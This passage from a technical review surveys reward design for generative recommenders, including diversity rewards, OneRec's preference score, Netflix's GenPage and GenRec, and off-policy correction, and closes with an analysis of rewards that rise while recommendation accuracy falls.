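| MODT4R | 0.272 | 0.724 | 0.248 | 0.763 | 0.245 | 0.815 |

On the two shopping logs, rewarding accuracy alone narrowed the range of recommended items, and SMORL's additional rewards more than reversed this. Wang took the first three models' figures for these logs from the original SMORL paper. On LFM-1b, SMORL had lower coverage than SASRec, the model it was meant to diversify.

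*Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Diverse and Novel Recommendations* (Woo, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2025) reports another unfavourable rerun. It added SMORL to GRU4Rec, an older recommender based on a recurrent network, and averaged 50 training runs on ratings from 160 MovieLens users. Coverage@10 was 0.668 with SMORL and 0.677 without it, and NDCG@10 was also slightly lower with SMORL. Both reruns come from researchers who were proposing a rival method, and neither used the original logs, but they suggest that SMORL's gain in coverage depends on the data or on careful tuning.

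MODT4R, Wang's own method, labels each step of a recorded session with what followed, such as how many of the remaining items came from the least popular 90% of the catalogue. A Transformer then learns to predict the next item from the history and these labels, rather than to maximise a reward. When the system serves a user, the operator enters the desired values, and the model predicts an item that would fit them.

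One trained MODT4R model can therefore serve several trade-offs. Petrov and Macdonald suggest giving GPTRec its goal as an input for the same reason, but did not test this. MODT4R learns from recorded sessions, however, so it has little relevant training data when an operator requests more variety than any of those sessions contain.

### Judging items that nobody has seen

A system that seeks variety may recommend items it has never shown before, and the log contains no evidence of whether users want them. Neither ILD nor coverage can solve this problem. *Optimizing Novelty of Top-k Recommendations using Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it at Microsoft's Bing Ads, where a retrieval model matches search queries to advertisers' keywords. The researchers wanted a second model to find suitable keywords that the existing one missed.

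Novelty@k is the number of items in the new model's top $k$ that are missing from the existing model's top 200. GPT-3.5 supplies the missing feedback by judging, yes or no, whether a keyword expresses a similar but more general intent than the query. The reward for selecting a relevant keyword is 1 if the existing model does not already rank it highly and −0.5 if it does. Keywords judged irrelevant get 0 rather than a negative reward because GPT-3.5 sometimes rejects good ones.

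An irrelevant keyword therefore gets a higher reward than a relevant but familiar one. This makes sense because the model runs alongside the old system and doesn't need to find the same keywords again, but it would make little sense if the model replaced that system. This kind of novelty is also a sum over items, so the model can score each keyword separately, without a partial list.

The test used a catalogue of 33 million keywords. All fine-tuned models trained on the same new data. The conservative version of the method pushes the model away from the existing system's top keyword for each query, and the aggressive version pushes it away from the top five.

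| Model | Novel keywords in top 50 | Recall@100 (%) | Precision@3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | – | 45.0 | 63.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.6 | 49.1 | 65.5 |
| Reward, conservative | 14.5 | 46.8 | 70.0 |
| Reward, aggressive | 32.8 | 27.6 | 51.8 |

Recall measures how well a model recovers recorded clicks, and GPT-4 judged precision. The conservative version achieved twice the novelty of supervised fine-tuning with little loss of recall. When the search was for an electric tankless water heater from Home Depot, the existing model's suggestions mostly repeated those words. The new model's top five included "instant electric water heater", but also the much vaguer "domestic electrical appliances".

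Results on public data were mixed. On Amazon product reviews, the number of novel items in the top ten rose from 1.9 to 3.6 with nearly the same recall. On ORCAS, a log that matches search queries to web pages, the conservative version had 2.64 novel pages in its top 50, compared with 0.65 after three passes of supervised training. But ten passes gave 2.82, with recall about one percentage point lower. Part of the novelty therefore comes from training a different model for longer.

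Sharma and colleagues also give a formal reason for starting with a trained recommender. After $t$ updates, their bound on how far the policy falls short of the best achievable reward is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p_0^2\, t}$$

where $p_0$ is the lowest probability that the starting policy gives to the best action for any query. The bound assumes that training never lowers this probability. If the starting model makes the best action ten times as probable, the same bound holds after a hundredth of the updates.

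Their second claim is less convincing. Their policy takes one query and one item as input and decides only whether to select the item. They argue that this makes the bound grow linearly with the number of items instead of quadratically. But the bound also contains the inverse of the rarest state's probability. When every pair of query and item is a separate state, that term also grows with the number of items, which cancels the advantage if all pairs are equally likely.

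Unlike GPTRec, this method was tested live, for ten days on Bing. Adding the conservative model raised relevant ads per query by 1% and ad clicks per search by 0.26%. The control group had the existing system without a second model, so the test does not show how much a second model with ordinary supervised training would have raised these numbers.

Woo and colleagues instead use a language model to suggest films. Their method, LAAC, trains a small recommender together with a critic, a network that estimates the value of recommending each film. The critic's training objective favours films the language model suggests. It also has a term that keeps the critic's estimates close to the recorded ratings, and a second that keeps them close to the values of films that users have rated. Strengthening the second term improved accuracy but reduced novelty.

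LAAC raised NDCG@10 from GRU4Rec's 0.034 to 0.039 on the 160 users. Coverage@10 rose from 0.677 to 0.690, and coverage of the less popular half of the catalogue rose from 0.376 to 0.424. The language models had poor accuracy on their own, but each prompt offered only 100 randomly chosen films out of 3,503, so the recorded film was among the options about 3% of the time. The models would have had low accuracy even with good information about the users' tastes, so the result is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that they lacked it.

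### Keeping diversity tied to relevance

Diversity is easy to raise if relevance does not matter, so it is important how a reward combines the two. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model with about a billion parameters that writes out a whole list of item titles. As in GPTRec, each recommendation can depend on the earlier ones. The training method, BLADE, uses GRPO but replaces the raw reward with a measure of how a list ranks among others.

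BLADE builds on best-of-N, which generates $N$ lists and keeps the one with the highest reward. On a log of CD purchases, best-of-N with four lists raised NDCG@5 from 0.028 to 0.047 but took four times the computation. A live service could use it for ILD but not for NDCG, because computing NDCG requires the items the user has yet to choose. During training, those choices are already recorded, and BLADE teaches the model to produce high-reward lists at the first attempt.

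For each generated list $y$, BLADE estimates the share of lists with a lower reward,

$$\hat F(y) = \frac{n_{\text{ref}} + \tau\, n_{\text{new}}}{M + \tau G}$$

and uses $(N-1)\log \hat F(y)$ as the new reward. Here $n_{\text{ref}}$ counts the worse lists among $M = 128$ from the original model, and $n_{\text{new}}$ counts those among $G = 16$ from the current one. The setting $\tau$ controls how much the current lists count.

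Suppose two lists each beat all 128 original lists. With $\tau = 0$ they receive the same reward, so the model cannot learn which is better. With $\tau = 0.3$, a list that also beats 15 of the current lists gets $\hat F = 0.998$, and one that beats only 5 gets 0.975.

BLADE reached an NDCG@5 of 0.041 on the CD log, 45% above supervised fine-tuning. Gains on logs from Steam and the book site Goodreads were about 10% and 13%. These gains are much larger than GPTRec's from a reward for accuracy. Supervised training on titles, one word piece at a time, probably leaves more room for improvement than imitating the finished lists of an accurate recommender.

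Chen, Gao and colleagues then tried goals beyond accuracy and found that training on such a goal alone can quickly ruin relevance. When they rewarded the model only for matching the genre shares in the user's history, a form of calibration, the mismatch shrank during training, but recall@5 fell almost to zero. A list can have exactly the right mix of genres and still contain nothing the user would choose. The KL penalty in their GRPO objective evidently did not prevent the collapse.

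They therefore added NDCG to the reward, as Petrov and Macdonald had done. When the reward was NDCG plus $\lambda$ times ILD, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 raised diversity markedly, and even at 0.5 accuracy stayed above that of supervised fine-tuning. Their ILD compares sets of genres and can reach 1, so its values are not comparable with GPTRec's. All tests used old logs. For diversity, they compared BLADE only with the supervised model and with BLADE without the diversity term, so it remains unknown whether BLADE would beat a good re-ranker.

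Adding the two terms has a weakness that a well-chosen weight can reduce but not remove: a varied list with no relevant items still earns a reward. Kuaishou's OneRec team avoids this in the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) by multiplying. Their language model first writes a long chain of reasoning about the user's interests and then generates $K$ items from it, each as a semantic ID. The reward for an item is

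$$R = \text{match} \times \frac{m-1}{K-1}$$

where the match is 1 if the item is among those the user actually chose and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of different first codes among the $K$ items. Since similar items share their first code, $m$ roughly counts categories.

Suppose $K = 8$ and one item is a hit. The reward is $3/7 \approx 0.43$ if the eight items have four different first codes, and 1 if they have eight. Without a hit, the reward is zero however varied the set is. It is also zero when all the items share their first code, even if one is a hit, so the model gets no credit for a correct guess about a user who has only one interest.

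The OneRec team removed the diversity factor in one experiment on recommending live streams. Recall was lower without it, and the difference was larger when they counted more recommendations per user. They explain related results by saying that GRPO concentrates probability on a few items the model is confident about, which helps the first recommendation more than the thirtieth. A diversity reward counteracts this. They judged the experiment by recall alone and did not report how varied the recommendations became.

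OneReason was also tested live for ten days in Kuaishou's advertising for local services, with 5% of traffic in each group. Revenue rose by 4.5% when its recommendations were used directly, and by 8.2% when its output was also fed into the existing recommender. The team had trained the model further for this setting, and the control group used the previous system, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the diversity factor.

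## Rewards from real users: learned reward models and direct feedback

Petrov and Macdonald could compute a reward for any list GPTRec generated. User satisfaction has no such formula, because it depends on how people respond, and logs record responses only to what the service displayed. During fine-tuning, a model generates many recommendations that no user sees. Developers can train a reward model to predict the missing responses, reweight the logged responses to match what the new model would have displayed, or show the new model's recommendations to users and wait for their responses.

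### Estimating a response nobody gave

Suppose a service showed video A on 90 of 100 visits and video B on the other 10. Users liked A 27 times and B 5 times. The developers want to know how many likes a new policy would get if it showed A on 10% of visits and B on 90%.

Off-policy correction multiplies each logged response by

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of showing item $a$ to a user in state $s$, and $\pi_{\text{log}}$ is the old system's. The weight is $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$ for A and $0.9/0.1 = 9$ for B. The estimate is $(27 \times 0.11 + 5 \times 9)/100 = 0.48$ likes per visit, which is correct if users like A 30% of the time and B 50% of the time.

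However, nearly all of this estimate comes from ten visits. Two more likes for B would have raised it to 0.66. Capping the weights at 5 makes such jumps smaller, but it also lowers the estimate to 0.28.

A reward model is less sensitive to a few lucky likes because it can learn from many similar videos. If it predicts a 30% chance of a like for A and 40% for B, the estimate is 0.39, which is too low, but this error can't be detected from the predictions alone. A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's estimate and adds the average of its weighted errors on the logged visits. B got five likes and the model predicted four, so the correction is $9 \times 1/100 = 0.09$ and the total is again 0.48. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that such an estimate is roughly unbiased if either the reward model or the display probabilities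 are accurate.

YouTube used off-policy correction to train a model that selects candidates from millions of videos. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, sum the following update over the logged recommendations:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)}\, R\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $R$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, such as watch time, and the gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $a$ more probable. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratio for every later recommendation. Ten ratios of 2 give a weight of 1,024, and ten ratios of 0.5 give about 0.001. Chen, Beutel and colleagues therefore keep only the first ratio and accept a small bias.

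They also had to estimate $\pi_{\text{log}}$, because several systems chose the videos on YouTube, many of which the researchers did not control, and some of these systems always made the same choice in the same situation. A second output layer of the network learned from the log how often the systems, taken together, recommended each video.

Another factor adjusts the update because YouTube recommends several videos at once. If the policy drew $K$ videos independently, a given video would be among them with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Raising this probability instead of $\pi$ multiplies the update by $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this factor equals one when $K = 1$. For $K = 10$, it is 9.1 for a video with a probability of 0.01 and only 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.5. Once a video is almost certain to be recommended, training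 largely stops promoting it, which leaves room for others, though these may be very similar to it because the factor ignores what the videos contain.

Matveev and colleagues tested a correction with up to ten ratios on Yambda-5B, the Yandex music log. A track earns 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for the share the user played. The table gives doubly robust estimates of the total reward per listening session. The logged sessions averaged 0.586.

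| Training method | Estimated session reward |
|---|---|
| Predict the next recommended track in the log | 0.605 |
| Predict only tracks that users liked or played in full | 0.618 |
| Learn from rewards, without correction | 0.613 |
| Learn from rewards, with correction | 0.631 |

Without the correction, learning from rewards did worse than discarding the tracks that users had neither liked nor finished. Matveev and colleagues got the best results from a mild correction, which capped the weights at 0.5. Most ratios start near 1, because the new policy begins as a copy of their model of the old recommender. The cap therefore roughly halves most weights at first, which has little effect because training divides by the sum of the weights. With this cap, a rarely recommended track never gets more weight than an ordinary one, and the correction mainly reduces the influence of choices that the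 new policy has moved away from. Raising the cap to 10 left the estimated reward unchanged but lowered recall@100 from 0.309 to 0.281.

The estimates are uncertain. With reweighting alone, the next-track model's estimated session reward was 1.31, more than twice the actual reward of the recommender it had learned to imitate. The doubly robust estimates look more plausible, but Matveev and colleagues did not run a live test.

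### OneRec's preference score

Kuaishou chose a reward model for the first version of OneRec. *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec team, 2025) argues that a generator trained only on displayed videos cannot do better than the system that selected them. To get past that limit, OneRec generates its own candidates during training, and a second network gives each one a preference score (P-Score).

The P-Score combines several responses, including clicks, likes and long views. The network has a separate part for each response and a final layer that outputs one number $p$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

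$$-\sum_x w_x \big[ y_x \log p + (1-y_x)\log(1-p) \big]$$

where $y_x$ is 1 if the user gave response $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_x$ is the weight of that response. The OneRec team presents this as a personalised alternative to adding up predicted responses with fixed weights. But if the weights $w_x$ are the same for everyone, the value of $p$ that minimises the expected loss is

$$p^* = \frac{\sum_x w_x\, P(y_x = 1 \mid \text{user, video})}{\sum_x w_x}$$

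This is again a weighted average with fixed weights. If a user has a 60% chance of clicking and a 2% chance of liking, and a like has nine times the weight of a click, the score is $(0.6 + 9 \times 0.02)/10 = 0.078$. The probabilities differ between users, but the operator still decides how many clicks a like is worth.

Generating and scoring candidates takes a lot of compute, so OneRec does it for only a random 1% of users. It generates 512 videos for each, and a variant of GRPO raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Supervised training on displayed videos continues alongside and keeps the model from drifting too far, so the loss has no KL term. OneRec excludes the half of sessions with the shortest play times from this supervised data.

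The choice of reward had a large effect. In one series of live tests, the generator without reinforcement learning raised watch time by 4.6% over Kuaishou's older multi-stage system but lowered video views by 12.8%. The team then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only the predicted chance that a user would properly view a video. With groups of 512 candidates, the gain in watch time grew to 5.7%, but the drop in views grew to 15.5%. Reinforcement learning with the P-Score as the reward raised both measures on the main Kuaishou app, watch time by 0.21% and video views by 0.17%, compared with OneRec without this reward.

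Reinforcement learning also made OneRec generate more invalid output, meaning combinations of codes that don't correspond to any video. After training with rewards, more than half of its output was invalid. Adding a reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95% and increased the time users spent in the app by 0.13%.

The team also used the reward for one of the platform's own goals, limiting videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and re-edit other material. OneRec recommended more of these videos, so the team multiplied their P-Score by a factor below one whenever their share exceeded a limit. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

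In the main live test, the tuned generator alone only matched the older system. Time in the app rose by 0.01% on Kuaishou and 0.06% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, while comments fell by 1.6% and 2.2%. When the reward model also chose among the generated videos for each request, time in the app rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, and comments rose by 5.3% and 3.2%. In Yan and Li's results for ReAlign, most of the gain also came from using a reward model to select among candidates.

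The P-Score rates one video at a time, so it does not account for variety within a list. Matveev and colleagues add that such a system learns to recommend what its reward model scores highly, which is not the same as increasing users' long-term satisfaction.

### Watch time as a direct reward

By the time Kuaishou developed the second version, OneRec was handling a quarter of the traffic, so the log contained many responses to its own recommendations. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by the same team, describes a reward computed directly from these responses. This reward needs no extra generation or scoring, and no reward model whose errors the generator could exploit. But users have to receive the recommendations before anyone knows how good they are.

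The reward is based on watch time because every displayed video has one, whereas comments and follows are rare. Raw watch time favours long videos, so the program compares each watch time with the same user's earlier watch times for videos of similar length. It assigns a video of length $d$ to the group $\lfloor \log_b d \rfloor$, where the base $b$ sets the width of the groups. The score $q$ is the share of the user's earlier watch times in that group that are less than or equal to the new one.

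Suppose a user watches 40 seconds of a 50-second video, and $b = 2$. The video belongs to group 5, which covers lengths from 32 to just under 64 seconds. The user's history has eight videos in this group, with watch times of 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 38, 45 and 60 seconds. Six of the eight are at most 40 seconds, so $q = 6/8 = 0.75$. If the user had instead watched 40 seconds of a five-minute video, the comparison might have been with watch times of 10, 45, 90, 120 and 200 seconds, and $q$ would have been 0.2.

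Videos in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1, unless the user marked them as disliked. Disliked videos get −1, and all others get 0. If the cut-off in the batch is 0.7, the 50-second video counts as a success.

This score measures whether a video held a user's attention better than usual, not whether the user was satisfied. About a quarter of each batch counts as a success regardless of how good the recommendations were overall, and a video the user skipped after one second counts as neutral.

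The team tested this reward on live traffic with and without OneRec's own recommendations in the training data. The number of training samples was about the same. The table shows changes on the main app compared with the first OneRec.

| Measure | Only the older system's recommendations | OneRec's recommendations included |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Watch time | +1.05% | +0.65% |
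| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |

On Kuaishou Lite, the change in comments went from −4.86% to +5.07%. The team concludes that the model can improve by learning from responses to its own output. This is plausible because those responses concern the kinds of videos it is likely to recommend.

But the two sets of data also differ in whether the probability of choosing each video is known. It is known for OneRec's own recommendations but not for the older system's, so for those, training uses the current model's probability in place of the original one. The ratio of current to original probability used in training is then always 1, so nothing corrects for which videos the older system tended to show. (These samples can also destabilise training, which the team addressed with an algorithm called GBPO.) The test cannot separate the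 effect of knowing the probabilities from the effect of learning from the model's own choices.

A second live test compared the new reward with the P-Score and with a hybrid trained on both. All three versions used the new architecture, and the changes are again relative to the first OneRec on the main app.

| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
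| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |
| Shares | +12.02% | +0.80% | +5.27% |

The team's explanation is that each reward promotes what it measures. The P-Score includes likes and similar responses, while the feedback reward consists almost entirely of watch time. Time in the app, the team's most important measure, differs by at most 0.03 percentage points among the three versions, and the first OneRec report treats changes of about 0.1% as significant. The test therefore gives no good reason to think that direct feedback increases time in the app more than a reward model does, although direct feedback takes less computation.

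The "user feedback" version had the same settings as the version that raised comments by 6.39% in the first test, but this time comments rose by only 0.94%. Neither table has confidence intervals, so the results are better evidence that comments rose than of how much they rose.

The deployed model was larger and trained with direct feedback alone. Time in the app rose by 0.47% on Kuaishou and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite compared with the first OneRec, but the new architecture and longer user histories also contributed to these gains.

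In the main test, only some requests in the test group reached OneRec-V2. When the team sent it every request from an additional 1% of traffic, comments on the main Kuaishou app rose by 29%, but views of "cold-start" videos, which have little viewing history, fell by 45% there and by 37% on Kuaishou Lite. "Cluster density" rose by 12% and 8%, respectively. The report does not define this measure, but the name suggests that the recommended videos had become more alike. The test compared complete systems, so the reward may not be the cause. Still, a reward based on watch time and dislikes has no term that would counteract either change.

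### Netflix's reward for a whole page

*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a system from Netflix, is closer to GPTRec because each choice depends on the earlier ones. It uses one Transformer to generate an entire homepage, row by row and from left to right. Every row, such as "Korean TV Shows", and every title is a single token. The model first learns to reproduce pages that users responded to positively.

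Netflix already had a formula that converts a user's response to a displayed title into a number. Finishing a series in one night scores higher than watching ten minutes of a film, and a title the user abandons gets a negative value. The reward for a page is the sum over the titles the user saw. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict this sum from the whole page for pages that nobody has seen. They preferred it to off-policy correction because correction weights can vary widely.

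The reward model learned from pages that Netflix's existing system had produced, so its predictions are most reliable for similar pages. A KL penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the initial model, which imitates those pages. But the penalty also discourages good pages unlike any that Netflix has displayed.

Wang and colleagues tuned the policy with a variant of GRPO. They added rules to the reward, for instance that a page must consist of rows and that commercially important rows must not appear too far down.

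Reinforcement learning made the pages more diverse, even though diversity was not part of the reward. Wang and colleagues measured diversity as the distance between the learned vectors of the titles on a page. They plot it relative to the initial model and call the increase substantial, but don't give a number. They think this suggests that the policy chooses titles based on the whole page instead of choosing each one separately.

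This explanation fits the model by Peng and colleagues, in which a second film of the same kind adds less once the first has met the user's need. A reward model can learn this from engagement only if it takes the whole page as input instead of scoring each title separately. The explanation would also account for the contrast with Kuaishou's OneReason, where GRPO concentrated probability on a few items unless the reward included diversity. However, the same reward model both trains and evaluates the policy, an evaluation Wang and colleagues call "largely circular", so the added diversity could partly reflect the reward model's errors. Training the same policy with a reward that scores titles separately would help test the explanation. If it is correct, diversity should rise less.

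Netflix had not tested this version on users. The version in the live test used weighted binary classification, which learns only from titles and rows that users saw, plus random negative examples. A positive reward gives a title the label 1, a negative reward gives it the label 0, and the size of the reward becomes the example's weight. The model learns to predict the label from the user's history and the page so far. To build a page, it repeatedly adds the row or title with the highest score.

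Wang and colleagues interpret this score as the value of adding the title, but it is not the expected reward. Suppose half of the users binge-watch a series, for a reward of 3, and the other half abandon it, for a reward of −0.5. Leaving aside the random negatives, the score that minimises the loss is

$$\log \frac{0.5 \times 3}{0.5 \times 0.5} = \log 6$$

A series with rewards of 0.3 and −0.05 gets the same score, although its expected reward is a tenth as large. Random negatives reduce this effect because the second series has less positive weight to offset them.

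In a 14-day test against Netflix's existing homepage system, the best of five GenPage versions raised the company's main engagement measure by 0.24%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17% to 0.30%. All five versions brought significant gains. The service also responded 20% faster. In the test, GenPage still used the existing system's candidate rows and titles, so it had not replaced all the earlier stages.

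The mix of titles also changed, for example between new and established titles and between films and series. Wang and colleagues had not intended these changes. They suspect that GenPage personalises more precisely and so exposes flaws in older components, such as the reward formula.

### Weighting the log or steering the output

GenRec, another Netflix system, uses a language model to rank the catalogue from a written description of a user's history. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, include rewards without reinforcement learning by minimising

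$$-\sum_n w_n \log \pi(v_n \mid x_n)$$

where $v_n$ is a title that a user engaged with, $x_n$ is the description, and $w_n$ is a weight based on several reward models. Some of these models estimate whether the engagement is likely to bring the user back or lead to more exploration of the catalogue. Others adjust the balance between films, games and other kinds of content.

Suppose 60% of users with a certain history choose a film with an average weight of 1, and 40% choose a series with an average weight of 3. The weighted shares are 0.6 and 1.2, so an ideally trained model gives the film a probability of one third and the series two thirds. The series now ranks first. But a title that the service never displayed has no engagements to weight, and frequently displayed titles keep their advantage.

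This loss produces the same updates as YouTube's method without the display ratio, with $w_n$ in place of $R$. The uncorrected version that Matveev and colleagues tested is therefore a reward-weighted loss. It achieved a higher estimated session reward than ordinary next-track training, but a lower one than training only on liked or completed tracks. Netflix's weights may work better, since they come from models of long-term behaviour.

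Li, Houthooft and colleagues chose the weighted loss because it is simple, stable and needs little compute. GRPO improved results further in preliminary experiments, but training with it took too much compute. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the company's core metric by 0.006% over the existing ranker, a statistically significant gain. GenRec's final training stage used about one-fortieth as many labelled examples. The test compared complete rankers, so it does not show how much the reward weights contributed.

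Reward-guided decoding leaves the generator unchanged and applies the reward while it is choosing an item's codes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, developed it for live streams on Kuaishou. At each step, beam search ranks a possible code $j$ by

$$\log P(j) + \frac{R(j)}{\beta}$$

where $P(j)$ is the generator's probability, $R(j)$ is the predicted reward and $\beta$ sets how closely the result follows the generator. This ranking follows from maximising the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the generator, the same trade-off that a KL penalty imposes during reinforcement learning. The derivation covers one code at a time, so it does not guarantee the best complete item.

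A small additional network predicts the probability $r$ of a response, such as a click, from the codes chosen so far. The reward is the log-odds of that prediction, $R = \log(r/(1-r))$, and a code that the generator gives probability $p$ has the score $\log p + R/\beta$. Suppose the generator gives one code a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1, while their predicted click rates are 5% and 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the scores are −3.46 and −3.69, so the first code scores higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, they are −6.40 and −5.08, so the second scores higher.

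Early guidance matters because beam search may drop a promising code at the first step, and a later re-ranker cannot bring it back. But predicting rewards for every option would take too long, so Yang and colleagues apply the reward broadly when choosing the first code and only to a shortlist for the other codes.

An operator can change $\beta$ or switch to another reward without retraining the generator, whereas GenRec has to be retrained. This flexibility requires extra computation for every request, which GenRec avoids. Both methods score items individually and would need another step to account for variety within a list.

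In an offline comparison on Kuaishou's data, decoding guided by predicted clicks raised the average click score of the generated candidates by 3.2%, while GRPO raised it by 1.9%. The hit rate fell by about 0.4% with either method. The paper reports a smaller loss for guided decoding than for GRPO, but the hit rates it lists imply that the loss for guided decoding was slightly larger. In a two-week live test, guided decoding raised the click rate by 0.39% and the watch time of live streams by 0.69% compared with Kuaishou's existing system.

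## Rewards that rise while recommendations get worse

In Kuaishou's comparison of guided decoding and GRPO, both methods raised the predicted click score and slightly lowered the hit rate. In other experiments, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which training raises the reward but fails to improve, or even harms, what the reward was meant to measure.

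Rewards can rise while recommendations get worse for two reasons. The reward model may mispredict the metric that developers care about, so that training makes the recommender favor items the reward model overrates. Or the reward may match the metric exactly, but the metric is a poor measure of what people want.

### Four rewards for one recommender

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained a small language model to write the title of the next product a customer would buy. Their method, ReRe, uses GRPO with groups of 16 titles and allows only titles from the catalogue. They compared four rewards:

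- Exact match is MiniOneRec's basic reward, which counts only the recorded next item.
- The ranking reward adds MiniOneRec's penalty for highly ranked wrong items.
- The semantic reward is the similarity between the text of the generated item and that of the recorded one.
- The collaborative reward is the score that a trained SASRec model gives the item for this user.

The table shows accuracy on two logs of Amazon purchases, with SASRec's own accuracy for comparison.

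| Reward | Industrial hit@10 | NDCG@10 | Toys hit@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.171 | 0.122 | 0.109 | 0.073 |
| Ranking | 0.171 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.076 |
| Semantic | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.056 | 0.031 |
| Collaborative | 0.089 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| SASRec alone | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.037 |

During training, the semantic and collaborative rewards kept rising even when NDCG@10 was falling. The exact-match reward moved together with accuracy, as expected, since both count only the recorded item. The evidence for the ranking reward is that training with it gave the highest final accuracy of the four.

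A semantic reward can favour items that nobody would choose. Suppose a customer has a 40% chance of buying product A next, and a 30% chance each of buying B or C. These three products have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and a fourth, D, has a similarity of 0.8 to all three. If the reward is similarity to the recorded purchase, recommending A earns $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ on average, while recommending D earns 0.8 but never matches the purchase. Tan and colleagues did not test whether this caused the decline.

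The collaborative result is odder, because a model that had copied SASRec's ranking would have been as accurate as SASRec. The model may have done worse partly because it started without supervised training on the log. The figures for the ranking reward match those of the ReRe version that skipped this training, so in this comparison SASRec's scores were probably the model's only information about what customers buy. The KL penalty also did little to limit drift, since its weight was only 0.001 and the reference model changed along with the policy.

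In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) began with supervised training and then used SASRec's scores as the reward. On a log of beauty products, hit@10 barely changed, from 0.085 to 0.084, but the number of different products ranked first across 15,750 test users fell from 1,317 to 837. SASRec itself ranked 3,407 different products first. The stable average hid losses for some users. In all four main settings, hit@10 fell by 9% to 56% for those whose next purchase was a product of medium popularity.

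To find the cause, they split each score into two parts,

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

where $m(i)$ is item $i$'s average score across 4,000 purchase histories and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is how far user $u$'s score departs from it. Suppose product X has an average score of 5 and also scores 5 for this user, while product Y has an average of 2 but scores 4 for this user. The raw reward favours X. After subtracting the averages, X earns 0 and Y earns 2. GRPO's own subtraction doesn't have this effect, because it removes the average over one user's candidates and leaves X ahead of Y.

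A model trained on the item averages alone ranked only 32 different beauty products first. Training on the reward left after subtracting those averages gave 1,830, more than before reinforcement learning, but hit@10 dropped to 0.081. On a log of sports products, training on the uncorrected reward left 169 different products ranked first. Subtracting each item's average and dividing by its standard deviation raised that count to 1,652 and hit@10 from 0.042 to 0.046. Making the KL penalty ten times as strong barely changed the count on the beauty log, from 837 to 847.

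The item average contains some useful information, since people are more likely to buy popular products. That may explain why removing it reduced accuracy somewhat on the beauty log. Li and colleagues showed that the average contributes to the narrowing, but their experiments do not establish how much.

### Preference optimisation and easy comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It takes the recorded item $y_w$ and an item $y_l$ that the user did not choose, called a negative, and minimises

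$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The term $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, and the loss falls as the gap in this reward between the two items grows. Because logs provide many items that a user did not choose, a variant called DMPO compares the recorded item with the average of several such negatives.

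Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, found that adding negatives helped at first, but that beyond a certain number accuracy dropped sharply while the training loss kept falling. This can happen because the loss depends on the gap between the recorded item's implicit reward and the average for the negatives. Suppose there are 20 negatives and $\beta = 1$. Nineteen are easy to reject and have an implicit reward of −2. The last is as probable as the recorded item, and both have a reward of 0. The gap is 1.9 and the loss is 0.14. If training pushes the easy negatives to −4 and the hard one rises to 1 while the recorded item stays at 0, the gap grows to 3.75 and the loss falls to 0.02. But the hard negative is now 2.7 times as probable as the recorded item, so the model recommends it instead.

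Hu and colleagues saw signs of this in DMPO. During training, the share of negatives to which the model assigned at least as high a probability as the recorded item rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Their remedy, DynamicPO, uses only the negatives that the model currently ranks above the recorded item. If there are none, it sorts the negatives into three groups by probability and uses the most probable group. It also adjusts $\beta$ for each negative. These changes improved accuracy on logs of music, books and games.

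*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation* (ICML 2026) also reports training objectives that improve while recommendations stagnate or get worse. It attributes the problem to how these models learn from preference data. Its method, SIRIUS, adds learning signals that help separate relevant from irrelevant items, so that training does not concentrate on a small set of comparisons. DynamicPO instead narrows training to the hardest cases. Both reportedly improve accuracy on several benchmarks, so the number of comparisons probably matters less than whether the model can still learn from them.

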